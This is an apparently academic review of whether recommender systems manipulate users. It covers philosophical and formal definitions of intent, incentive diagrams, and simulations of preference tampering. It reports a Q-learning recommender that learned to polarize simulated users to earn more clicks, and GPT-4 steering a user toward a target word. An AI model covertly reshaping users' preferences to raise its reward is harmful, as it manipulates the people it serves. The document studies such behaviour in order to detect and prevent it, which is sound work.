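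Klenk's chapter on injustice avoids this difficulty by starting from the person affected. Klenk argues that behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. If Iago had been a robot, Othello would have had the same complaint about how he came by his jealousy. If a bad dream had caused the jealousy, the murder would have been just as tragic, but nobody would say Othello had been manipulated. On this approach, users could be victims of manipulation whether or not a recommender can be a manipulator. But to show that they are, one must first identify the injustice they suffered. Klenk allows the injustice to be trivial and expects to find one in any case that people are prepared to call manipulation, which makes the account difficult to test.

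### Whether the influence has to be hidden

For Susser and colleagues, an influence is hidden if people aren't conscious of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand their decision. They think this is what separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are both out in the open. People can take account of influences they know about, but a hidden one undermines their ability to decide for themselves. (*Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous.)

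Much manipulation is obvious to its target, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives peer pressure, nagging and guilt trips as examples. Sunstein recalls his grandmother telling his mother on the phone to visit, because "We'll probably die soon." His mother knew she was being manipulated and said afterwards, "She keeps promising!"

Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator tried to hide the strategy and failed. They focus on the attempt at covertness, though strictly speaking the manipulation succeeds only if the target doesn't notice it. This explanation fits some guilt trips, but nagging usually works because the other person notices it and wants it to stop. Radim Belohrad requires only that the manipulator's intent is covert. That helps with false flattery, where the target hears the compliment but doesn't know the motive, but not with nagging, where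 both the method and the motive are obvious.

The reply about attempts also makes the definition harder to apply to recommenders. In the learned shift, the user knows that software picks the videos, but not that it picks outrage because of how outrage will change their tastes. They could hardly find out, since the makers don't know either. The influence is hidden in the ordinary sense, but nobody tried to hide it, so it isn't manipulation if manipulation requires an attempt to hide the influence.

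Now suppose the platform learns what is happening and puts up a notice saying, "We choose videos that will make you want more videos like them." Users who read it might resist. In Mondragón Briseño's simulation of a book recommender, preferences changed by 9.79% when the system covertly pushed certain books, 4.01% when users were aware of its intentions, and 2.58% when it pushed none. The effect of awareness in such a model depends on how the modeller makes simulated readers respond to it, so these figures are weak evidence about real readers. And if real users read the notice and changed just as much as before, it would be strange to say that the notice had ended the manipulation.

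Disclosing information can even be a means of manipulation. *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (Klenk, 2023) discusses an argument by the philosopher Wang about the FICO credit score, which over 90% of American lenders use. The score is publicly known to reward paying bills on time. According to Wang, people come to treat such rules as natural and stop questioning them, which suits the lenders and exploits a vulnerability. Klenk doubts that following norms is a vulnerability, but agrees that a company can disclose information manipulatively if it doesn't care whether the information reveals reasons. A recommender platform could do this with its explanations. If it tests several versions of "Recommended because you watched…" and keeps whichever gets the most clicks, the label may be true and visible but still be there only because it gets clicks.

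Klenk argues that manipulators often exploit vulnerabilities, but that this isn't what makes them manipulators, just as police officers sometimes use physical force, but force isn't what makes something police work. The same seems true of covertness. It makes many kinds of manipulation more effective and harder to resist, and auditors have good reason to look for it, but open manipulation is too common for covertness to be a requirement.

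### Three of the test cases

The accounts disagree most about cases in which intention and effect come apart.

| Account | Learned shift | Incidental shift | Failed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | No, nobody intended it | No | An attempt |
| Noggle | No, unless software can try to do things | No | Yes, if staff tried to induce a mistake |
| Baron | If the makers were reckless | If the makers were reckless | At least an attempt |
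| Pepp and colleagues | Yes, if the videos bypass reasoning | Of viewing perhaps, of preferences no | No, without an influence |
| Klenk | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The failed plan is a reason to include intention in the definition, because its failure doesn't make what the staff did any more respectable. Effect-based definitions don't count it as manipulation. Noggle's original account does, since it applies whenever staff try to make users want something that the staff believe users have no good reason to want.

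The learned shift is awkward for the same accounts. Suppose the recommender's makers learn from an internal report that it gets its extra clicks by making people fonder of outrage, and they leave it running. On Susser and colleagues' definition, there was no manipulation before the report, but there may be afterwards if the makers keep the system for the sake of those clicks and keep quiet about it. Someone who mainly cares about blame will accept this result, because the makers have become worse, but someone who mainly cares about users will find it absurd, because the software, the videos and the effect on users have not changed.

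### Describing the concept or improving it

Part of this disagreement is about what a definition is for. Pepp and colleagues distinguish between analysing the concept of manipulation that people already have and working out which concept would serve them best. They offer their explanatory condition for both purposes, but are more confident that it suits the second. Sunstein combines the two. He thinks a definition must first fit how people use the word, and then make the best sense of that use.

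If the purpose is to prevent every influence that damages people's decisions, Wood's broad concept may be the most useful. But chance influences such as the stranger and the mud are too many and too varied to be worth identifying. Pepp and colleagues prefer to single out things that influence people systematically, keeping their manipulative features as long as those features work. A recommender trained on engagement is a clear example. Leaving intentions out of the definition also makes such a system easier to regulate.

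Barnhill has come to doubt that settling the definition of manipulation is the most productive thing philosophers can do. She suggests asking what worries people when they call an influence manipulative. Sunstein lists six of her questions, none of which is about what the influencer intended. They include whether the influence is hidden, whether it plays on weaknesses and whether it undermines self-control.

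That list would serve an auditor well, but it doesn't show whether anyone acted on purpose, which may be what a court or an angry user most wants to know. Using "manipulation" for both purposes invites bad inferences. People who hear that an algorithm manipulated its users may conclude that the company schemed to do it, or they may hear that nobody intended it and conclude that nothing needs fixing. In their Cardiff post, *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, Pepp and colleagues separate the two issues by treating the algorithm itself as the manipulator and giving the company a duty to take proper precautions before releasing it.

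## Definitions of intent that apply to an algorithm

Software could have intentions without being conscious, if "intention" means something an observer can test. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) assumes that intent doesn't require a human brain. New Caledonian crows make hooks out of wire to reach food, and the law holds companies guilty of crimes. In both cases, people say that the crow or the company acted because of what the action would bring about.

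Formal definitions try to capture that "because". *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants. She wouldn't water them if they were certain to grow anyway, so she waters them to make them grow. She may also get her shoes wet, but she would still water the plants if her shoes were going to get wet anyway, so the wet shoes are a side effect.

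### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start with a rough version of this idea. Someone who does *a* intends an outcome if they would not have done *a* had it made no difference to that outcome. They then give a counterexample. Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and each death is worth 50 units of utility to him. He would still plant it if it could kill only one of them, whichever one that was, so the rough version implies that he intends neither death.

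Their exact definition gives an alternative action the same outcomes as *a*, and allows several outcomes to count together. An agent intends to affect the variables O by doing *a* if some set of variables O′, which includes O, meets two conditions. The main one, in slightly simplified notation, is:

Σ Pr(M, c) · U[A ← a] ≤ max over a′ in REF(a) of Σ Pr(M, c) · U[A ← a′, O′ ← o′(a)]

The sums cover every situation the agent considers possible. Each situation combines a causal model of the world, M, with background facts, c, and Pr is the probability the agent gives to that combination. U is the agent's utility in the world that results, and REF(a) is a set of alternative actions. The left side is the expected utility of *a*. The right side is the expected utility of the best alternative when the variables in O′ are set to o′(a), the values they would have had under *a*. The condition holds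 if some alternative is at least as good as *a* with those values fixed.

The other condition is that O′ is minimal, meaning that the inequality fails for every smaller set inside it. This excludes side effects. Louis would give up the bomb only if both people were going to die anyway, so the minimal set contains both deaths and he intends both. If he had cared only about Rufus, the minimal set would have contained only Rufus's death, and Sibella's would have been a side effect.

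### The learned and incidental shifts

In the gardening example, the recommender's utility is its expected clicks over ten rounds, and the outcome is the user's chance of clicking on outrage. Under the rough version, that chance stays at its starting value. Under the exact version, it rises as it would if the recommender showed ten outrage videos, whatever the recommender actually shows.

| Expected clicks | Learned shift | Incidental shift |
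|---|---|---|
| Chance held at its start: ten outrage videos | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Chance held at its start: ten gardening videos | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Chance rises regardless: ten outrage videos | 6.5 | 7.75 |
| Chance rises regardless: best alternative | 6.95 | 7.65 |
| Did the recommender intend the shift? | Yes | No |

The first two rows match the earlier finding that the recommender's choice depends on changing the user only in the learned shift, and the exact version gives the same result. If the user in the learned shift were going to grow fond of outrage anyway, the recommender would do best to show gardening for two rounds and then outrage. It showed outrage in those two rounds instead, so it did so to change the user. In the incidental shift, outrage would still be the best choice, so the recommender didn't intend the shift, even though it gained from it.

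The exact version gives the right answer for the learned shift only if REF(a) includes policies that mix the two kinds of video. Ten gardening videos earn 5.0 clicks however fond of outrage the user becomes, so if they were the only alternative, the shift would count as unintended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that results depend on the reference set. In one of their examples, someone takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay. An auditor who compared a recommender only with a rival that also pushes outrage would likewise not count the shift as intended, because the rival would cause it too.

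In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) train systems using a calculation like the rough version. They score each action as if the user's preferences had developed as they would under a default action, so the system gains nothing by changing them. In the gardening example, if the default keeps the user's preferences as they were at the start, a recommender trained this way would show gardening. It would still show outrage to the user in the incidental shift example, and that user's preferences would still change. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say their method is safe only where unplanned influence is unlikely to do harm.

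### Foreseen side effects and recklessness

Ashton bases definitions of intent on criminal law. An agent *directly intends* a result by an action if:

- it could have acted otherwise;
- it is able to observe or infer the result;
- by its own estimate, the action could foreseeably cause the result;
- it aims at the result, or it had an alternative that it expected to be less likely to cause it.

An agent can intend a result that is unlikely or never happens, so the staff in the failed plan intended to hook their users. An agent that directly intends a result also directly intends any means necessary to achieve it.

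The second half of the last condition is so broad that nearly every side effect an agent foresaw and could have avoided counts as directly intended. Ashton defends it as what courts do in practice, since they can't observe a defendant's aims and have to infer them from choices. But a recommender might forecast that showing outrage will make a user fonder of it, ignore the forecast, and show outrage because it gets the most clicks now. Showing gardening content would have been less likely to cause that change, so by this definition the recommender directly intended it.

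That leaves little for Ashton's separate category of *oblique intent*, which covers foreseen side effects. An agent obliquely intends a result if it intends something else and is almost certain that this result will follow, either from its action or from the action's success. The standard example is someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. The bomb may be unreliable, but the bomber is almost certain that the passengers will die if it works. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition doesn't count these deaths as intended, because the bomber would still want the insurance money if the passengers were going to die anyway. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), a companion paper by Ashton, adds oblique intent to their approach, with a definition that doesn't require knowing the actor's utility function.

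Oblique intent could cover the incidental shift if someone foresaw it. A myopic recommender predicts only the next click, not changes in preferences, but staff who have read an internal report on the shift might foresee it. Whether they are "almost certain" of it depends on how one describes the result. A feed with a 0.1% chance of making any one user fond of outrage probably won't change a particular user, but the chance that it changes at least one of 10,000 users is over 99.99%, if the effects on users are independent.

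Ashton describes recklessness but doesn't formally define it. Under the US Model Penal Code, people are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and this departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would act. They are negligent if they should have been aware of a risk, even if they weren't. Ashton thinks it may be harder to stop an algorithm from being reckless than from intending harm, because its programmers would need an outside standard for acceptable risk and a ranking of harms by severity. It is also unclear whether the standard should be a reasonable person or a reasonable algorithm.

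Another of Ashton's categories, *ulterior intent*, covers future conduct that an agent is already committed to. Suppose a recommender has a fixed policy of showing outrage-provoking content to any user who seems lonely, to change that user's tastes. It would have this intent before any lonely user signed up, and an auditor who could read the policy could identify the intent before anyone's tastes changed.

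### Inferring intent from behaviour

Ward and colleagues build on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, using a recommender as their running example. A user is equally likely to want comedy or drama, and watches anything that matches this preference or is addictive. The recommender gets a reward of 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. It can therefore get the same reward by matching the user's preference or by always showing addictive content.

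Now suppose that the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which also counts as watching. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define what it is to intend a specific result, and they require the result to be the best one the agent considers possible. For this recommender the best result is a sleeping user, so by that definition it intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep, which it can't influence. Ward and colleagues correct this by looking at the circumstances in which the recommender's choice makes a difference. By their definition, it intends the user to watch only when the user is awake.

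A recommender that intends people to watch may be serving their preferences or showing them addictive content, so finding this intention doesn't show that it is manipulating them. An auditor has to test for a more specific intention, such as changing what users like.

Because a system's beliefs are hard to inspect, Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test. Under this test, a system intended an outcome if it changes its policy when that outcome is held fixed. They prove that the test agrees with their belief-based definition if the system finds the best policy in every altered environment and changes policy only when it gains by doing so.

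They apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. Some agents had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When experimenters placed the coin in front of such an agent, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for going there. Agents that had trained with the coin in many places changed course to reach it, so they intended to get it.

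Ward and colleagues also tested OpenAI's language model GPT-4. When they told it to make a user say "banana", it kept dropping hints after the user mentioned apples and stopped once the user mentioned bananas. In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read naively, this result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. One explanation is that fixing the outcome also gave GPT-4 new information, because the extra sentence alerted it to what the text was about.

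Applying this test to a recommender is harder, because nobody can fix a real person's tastes. An auditor could instead use simulated users, such as those from the learned model of Carroll, Dragan and colleagues:

1. Train the recommender on the simulated users and record how their preferences change.
2. Make their preferences follow the same path whatever the recommender shows.
3. Retrain the recommender in this altered simulation and compare its policy with the original one.

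In the learned shift, the retrained recommender would open with gardening, which shows that the original had intended the change. Retraining is necessary because a finished recommender can't detect that its choices no longer affect the user, so it would go on showing outrage. The test is therefore partly a test of the training process. It would also miss the failed plan, where preferences never moved and there is no change to hold fixed. A belief-based definition can include that case because the staff expected preferences to change.

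### Systems without a model of the user

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition requires knowing the agent's utility function and its model of the world. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that these world models are often implicit, for instance in model-free reinforcement learning, where a system learns which actions earn reward without learning to predict their other consequences. Such a system could produce the learned shift by assigning a high value to showing outrage early, without predicting that the user will change.

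Ashton thinks that model-free systems plan implicitly, because later rewards affect how they value earlier actions. But it is doubtful whether such a system "foresees" the change by its own estimate, as the definition of direct intent requires. If it doesn't, a company could avoid a finding of intent by choosing a system that has the same effect on users but makes no forecasts. The behavioural test avoids this problem but requires the auditor to have a good model of the user.

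### Choosing the variables

The results also depend on which variables the modeller includes, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge. Suppose a long-horizon recommender serves the user in the incidental shift case. If the user's chance of clicking on outrage is the only outcome variable, the recommender doesn't intend the shift. But a modeller could split the 7.75 expected clicks into 6.0 that the videos would have earned with the user's original tastes and 1.75 that come from the shift. For gardening, the figures are 5.0 and 0.

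Gardening would earn 6.75 if it also came with the 1.75, and 6.0 if it came with the 6.0 instead. It would match outrage, at 7.75, only if it came with both. The minimal set therefore contains both kinds of clicks, and the recommender intends to gain from the shift, much as Louis intends both deaths. A myopic recommender doesn't intend this, because its utility excludes later clicks.

This is a more exact version of the difficulty with "partly" in Pepp and colleagues' condition. Whether the shift counts as intended under the formula depends on how the modeller describes the gain, so an auditor would need to fix the variables before seeing the result.

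### Intent in retraining and selection

A company can also select for a preference shift that none of its models aims at, as in the earlier case of a platform choosing between two myopic recommenders. Suppose version A first tries three outrage videos, which is enough to make it keep showing outrage, and version B shows only gardening. With users like the one in the learned shift, A gets 6.5 clicks and B gets 5.0, so the company keeps A.

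If the user's chance had stayed at 0.2, version A would have returned to gardening after its trials and earned 4.1 clicks, and the company would have kept version B. The shift therefore explains the company's choice, even though neither version accounts for clicks beyond the next one and the staff may have seen only the totals.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) assesses intent at the level of design. An outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. This definition covers a company that picks a long-horizon objective to change its users. Version A is a less clear case, because the shift is why it was kept but not why anyone built it.

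Ashton discusses a case in which a Singapore court had to decide whose state of mind counts when algorithms trade with each other. One trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the going rate, using a fallback price that its programmer had set months before. Because the program was deterministic, the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing it. That reasoning is hard to extend to a recommender whose behaviour comes from months of retraining and selection.

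Farquhar and colleagues tested a remedy on a simulated population of recommenders, in which copies of the best performers regularly replaced the worst. They calculated each recommender's score as if users' preferences had not responded to it. Preferences then drifted less, with little loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, as it did even with random recommendations, because the simulated users always grew more interested in whatever they saw. A company could score its own experiments this way if it had a good enough model of its users.

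### Measuring goals in trained models

Recent research has mostly measured goals in language models and other software agents rather than in recommenders. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a model uses its abilities. The researchers estimate these abilities separately, then compare the model's performance with the best those abilities would allow. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four of the larger tasks. Separating aims from abilities would also help with recommenders, since a recommender that fails to change its users may still aim to change them but lack the ability.

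*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a measure of intention for agents whose policies are close but not identical to the best policy for reaching some goal. An agent may fall short because its training stopped early, because it has several goals, or because its training environment differed from the real one. All three reasons could apply to commercial recommenders. But closeness to the best policy can't distinguish the two main test cases. Showing outrage in every round is the best way to make either user fond of outrage, whether or not the recommender is trying to do that. An auditor still needs to know what the recommender would do if preferences couldn't change.

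Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, add evidence from inside the model. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through small grids toward a goal square. When a grid contained a key but no door, the agent picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. The researchers also used probes, which are small models trained to read information from another model's internal activity, to recover a rough map of the agent's position and the goal. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map.

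A similar probe might show whether a recommender represents how a user's tastes will change. That would be useful evidence of foresight, although a system could represent the change without choosing videos because of it. Training the probe would be harder than it was for Arghal and colleagues, who knew the true position of everything on the grid. Nobody has a true record of a person's tastes, so researchers would probably have to train the probe on simulated users.

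Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goals objectively. A mouse that runs toward cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Likewise, a recommender that shows outrage may aim to make users like outrage, to make them more predictable, or to raise clicks by whatever works. Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the mathematics becomes intractable when agents respond to one another, as users do when they click strategically to shape their feeds. They conclude that measures of goals show only how well a formal model fits the system.

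However, an auditor may only need to know whether the recommender would show the same videos if the videos couldn't change the user. This is a narrower question than what the recommender's one true goal is, but different models of the simulated users could still give different answers.

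## Incentives to change users: a test between effect and intent

Before anyone uses a recommender system, engineers can look for an incentive to change users, because that incentive depends on what they reward in training and on what can affect that reward. They don't have to measure anyone's preferences or determine the system's intent.

### Paths from recommendation to reward

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) look for incentives by drawing causal influence diagrams. A decision node stands for what the system chooses, a utility node for what its training rewards, and structure nodes for everything else. An arrow into a decision node shows what the system knows when it chooses, and any other arrow means that one thing affects another.

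In their example, a recommender chooses posts using a model of the user's original opinions. The posts influence those opinions, and the user's clicks depend on both the posts and the influenced opinions. Recommendations can therefore raise clicks in two ways:

- posts → clicks
- posts → influenced opinions → clicks

The designers want the recommender to find posts that suit the user (the upper path), not to use the lower path.

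A system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if, for every optimal policy and given what the system knows, there is some alternative decision d for which

E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the total reward. On the left, the system acts as it normally would, but X takes the value it would have had if the system had chosen d. In the learned shift, the best policy shows ten outrage videos and gets 6.5 expected clicks. If the user's tastes had developed as they would under gardening videos, the same ten outrage videos would get 2.0. The recommender therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the user's tastes.

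Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the reward. A recommender would benefit from choosing the user's original opinions, for example, but it has no incentive to control them because no path leads from its decision to them. A myopic recommender also has no incentive to change the user's later tastes, because its reward is the next click, which comes before any change the video causes.

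A path shows only that an incentive is possible. If the gardening example lasted four rounds, the path through the user's tastes would still exist, but the best policy would show gardening. Clicks on gardening don't depend on how much the user likes outrage, so there would be no incentive. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams can't show how strong an incentive is.

This kind of incentive is also broader than intent. A long-horizon recommender serving the user in the incidental shift has an incentive on that user's tastes, because the clicks it gets depend on them. This is true even where the shift isn't intended under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula.

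### Incentives and actual influence

A system with an incentive may never act on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the system's performance, *revealed* if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the system behaves that way. A recommender might improve its predictions instead of pursuing a revealed incentive, because better predictions raise its performance more.

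A system can also change people without any incentive to do so, as the myopic recommender does in the incidental shift.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied this kind of drift more generally. In their simulation, a user's interest in an item determines the chance of a click. A click then moves the interest by a small amount specific to that item, and ignoring the item moves it by the same amount in the opposite direction. The recommender shows five items out of 100 at each of 5,000 steps. Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders, listed here from the fastest drift to the slowest:

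1. one that picks the items with the fastest-growing interest, which also maximizes clicks in the long run;
2. one that knows the user's current interests exactly and shows the top five items;
3. Thompson sampling, a standard method that learns from clicks while experimenting;
4. upper confidence bound, a similar method that tries every new item first;
5. one that picks items at random.

Only the recommender at the top of the list chooses items for their long-run effect, but the user's interests drifted under all five. With every recommender except the random one, the user's strongest interests and the items shown soon narrowed to the same five items.

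Jiang and colleagues built this drift into their simulated users. They prove that under rules like these, a user's interest in any item that keeps appearing will almost certainly grow or shrink without limit. Real people often tire of things instead. The simulation therefore shows that drift can happen without planning, but it doesn't show how common it is.

### Learnable and exploited tampering

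Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans apply these diagrams to reinforcement learning in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A diagram of only the recorded behaviour would omit the cause of this difference, so they add the user's hidden preferences. Recommendations can affect these preferences, which affect later clicks.

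They then define two properties:

- Tampering is *learnable* for a recommender if it has an instrumental goal to affect the user's preferences. This means that it can affect them and that doing so in a particular way would raise its expected reward.
- A recommender *exploits* tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

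| | Learned shift | Incidental shift, myopic recommender | Incidental shift, long-horizon recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click on outrage | 0.20 → 0.80 | 0.60 → 0.80 | 0.60 → 0.80 |
| Tampering is learnable | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recommender exploits tampering | Yes | No | No |

The definition of exploitation uses the same comparison as the retraining test for intent, but doesn't attribute beliefs or aims to the recommender. Unlike Zhu and colleagues' effect-based definition, it separates the learned shift from the incidental one.

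Kasirzadeh and Evans treat learnability as necessary for tampering, but their wording allows exceptions. One is the myopic recommender that keeps showing outrage videos after three trials. It would have gone back to gardening videos if the trials had not changed the user, so it exploits tampering by their definition, even though its reward gives it no goal of changing users.

The definition also counts any difference between the two policies, even one that benefits users. If listeners tire of songs they hear too often, a long-horizon music recommender will learn to space out their favourites, whereas in a world where repetition had no effect, it would play them constantly. The spacing hardly seems like tampering in the usual sense. The definition is also hard to apply in practice because two training runs rarely produce identical policies. An auditor would have to compare many runs from each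 world to separate exploitation from chance.

### A simulated recommender that polarized its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a recommender would learn to exploit tampering. The recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns one point per click. There are five types of user. A "strong left" user starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. A "moderate left" user starts at 0.3 for left-wing posts, 0.25 for centrist ones and 0.1 for right-wing ones. Two right-wing types mirror these, and the fifth type is centrist.

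Each time left-wing or right-wing users see a post from the other side, their chance of clicking on their own side's posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, though the chance cannot exceed 0.75. This simplifies a finding from social media research that seeing opposing views can make people more polarized. The recommender's only inputs are how many posts it has shown from each source and how many clicks those posts got.

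Kasirzadeh and Evans trained it with Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. They then ran 10,000 evaluation episodes for each type of user. With left-wing users, the recommender typically worked in three phases:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the episode, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts, and so found out which side the user was on.
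2. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, which got few clicks but made the user more partisan.
3. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing posts, which now got more clicks than they would have at the start.

The recommender did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists couldn't be polarized in this simulation, and it showed them what they already liked. The same three phases appeared with types of users that were absent from its training.

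The experimenters compared the learned policy with a crude one that picks sources at random for the first ten rounds and then sticks with whichever has done best. The crude policy earned a similar reward. The learned policy meets the looser reading of the gain condition, because polarized users click more on their own side's posts than they would have without the shift. It hardly meets the stricter reading, which compares it with another available policy, even though polarizing people is central to how it works. A regulator who required the stricter kind of gain might therefore clear the learned policy.

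However, the alternative also polarizes people a little. About a third of its ten random posts come from the opposing side, and some of its later clicks result from the polarization they cause. On the looser reading of gain, it also meets the effect-based definition, but it doesn't exploit tampering, because its fixed rule would be the same if users never changed. Measuring how much the learned policy gained from polarization would require comparing it with the best policy that never polarizes anyone, which this experiment didn't include.

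### Incentives that reappear in myopic systems

Krueger and colleagues show that making a recommender myopic can fail to remove its incentive to change users. In one of their tests, a learner chooses in each round between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating loses it half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round, much as a recommender might give up a click today for more clicks tomorrow. A myopic learner, which counts only the present round, should always defect.

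Simple learners almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although each learner still optimized only its present reward. Learners that had happened to cooperate earlier were getting higher rewards at the time of selection, so they were more likely to be copied.

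A myopic version of Q-learning failed the test in three of five runs without any such selection, cooperating 80–90% of the time. The learner usually repeated its previous action, so cooperation tended to come just after cooperation, when rewards were higher. It therefore attributed to the present action a benefit that came from the previous one. Something similar could happen to a recommender that shows outrage mostly to people who have already watched a lot of it. It would learn that outrage gets many clicks, but not that its own earlier recommendations were the reason.

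Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing users a type of article raises their interest in it, and users who like what they see come back more often. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, and users' interests drifted faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, usually until only one type remained. Such a platform could end up with more predictable users by driving the others away, without changing anyone's preferences. An auditor who compared average preferences at the start and end would mistake this for a preference shift, so an audit has to track individual users.

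Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that other learners benefit from its actions. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. Farquhar and colleagues later found that context swapping reduced drift at first by slowing learning, but later improved accuracy and led to more drift in the end.

### Removing the aim or removing the effect

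Everitt and colleagues suggest changing the reward instead. Engineers would train a separate model of what the user originally liked, and reward the recommender for the clicks that this model predicts. The recommender would then get no extra reward for changing the user's opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that such a model goes out of date. Someone who develops an interest in politics on their own would still see very little of it.

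Farquhar and colleagues' method of scoring actions as if preferences had followed a default course is a more general version of this. It covers any part of a system's environment that is *delicate*, meaning hard to write a suitable reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. The training goal, called a *path-specific objective*, rewards an action only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. In their simplest illustration, a robot must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river. A robot with a path-specific objective takes the long way, because its training calculates the reward as though the person would stay on the path whatever the robot did. But if the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short way.

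A recommender trained like this could respond to a user's new interest in politics, which partly answers the objection from Kasirzadeh and Evans. But it would also respond to changes it had caused by accident. If three trial videos had already made a user like outrage more, a calculation that holds preferences at their current level would favour showing the user more outrage.

To apply the method, engineers have to decide how preferences would develop by default. Farquhar and colleagues tried three options in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation: holding preferences fixed, assuming that each user comes to like their favourite topic slightly more at every step, and simulating users with a random recommender. All three reduced drift by similar amounts and added less than 15% to training time, though the random recommender worked slightly better. The mix of users changed as fast as before,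 because the experimenters had chosen to treat trying to win users' loyalty to the platform as legitimate.

These calculations are possible in a simulation, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments on real users generally can't identify path-specific effects beyond a single step. An engineer would have to rely on assumptions about how preferences develop.

A recommender trained this way may still change preferences as a side effect, so the method is safe only if the delicate part is what Farquhar and colleagues call *stable*, meaning hard to change by accident. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but survives being used as a hammer. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people meet influences from many directions and can think critically about them. However, the content that most interests someone may also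 be what would radicalize them. A recommender that aims only to hold their interest could then do the same damage as one that aims to radicalize them.

In the example of the incidental shift, removing the effect takes a larger penalty than removing the incentive. The change in taste is worth 1.75 clicks to the recommender. Subtracting those clicks from its score removes the incentive, but ten outrage videos still outscore ten gardening videos by 6.0 to 5.0. Subtracting them twice lowers the score for outrage to 4.25, so gardening wins. However, the recommender then scores lower when the user grows fonder of outrage, so it has an incentive to prevent that change. Krueger and colleagues warn against this, because people's preferences should be free to change in response to good arguments or evidence. Removing only the incentive allows such changes, though it also allows accidental harm.

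### How far ahead industrial rewards look

Whether real platforms have these incentives depends largely on what they reward their recommenders for. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, uses reinforcement learning in its OneRec recommender, which handled about a quarter of requests on its two main apps by mid-2025. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the reward for each video is a score that a model computes from predicted clicks, likes, viewing and other responses, with nothing added for what the user does later.

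Its successor, described in the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), uses real viewing time. It ranks the time a user spent on a video against the same user's record with videos of similar length. Videos in the top quarter of a training batch count as successes, and those the user marked as disliked count as failures. Kuaishou's shopping recommender, described in *OneMall* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), takes its reward from the company's ranking model. *HGenPush* (2026) describes a system that chooses which videos to promote in push notifications. The system gives each video 2 points if the user properly watches it and 1 for a like or a share, and subtracts 10 if the user reports it.

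| System | What earns reward | How far the reward looks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| OneRec | Predicted responses to a video | That video |
| OneRec-V2 | Unusually long viewing of a video | That video |
| HGenPush | What the user does after opening the notification | That visit |
| Pinterest | Saves, downloads and screenshots after a recommendation | The end of the session |

The rewards in OneRec and OneRec-V2 are too short-term to create an incentive to change lasting preferences. OneRec-V2's reward even slightly discourages such changes. If a user came to watch everything for longer, the viewing times in their history would rise too, and the same viewing time would rank lower against them.

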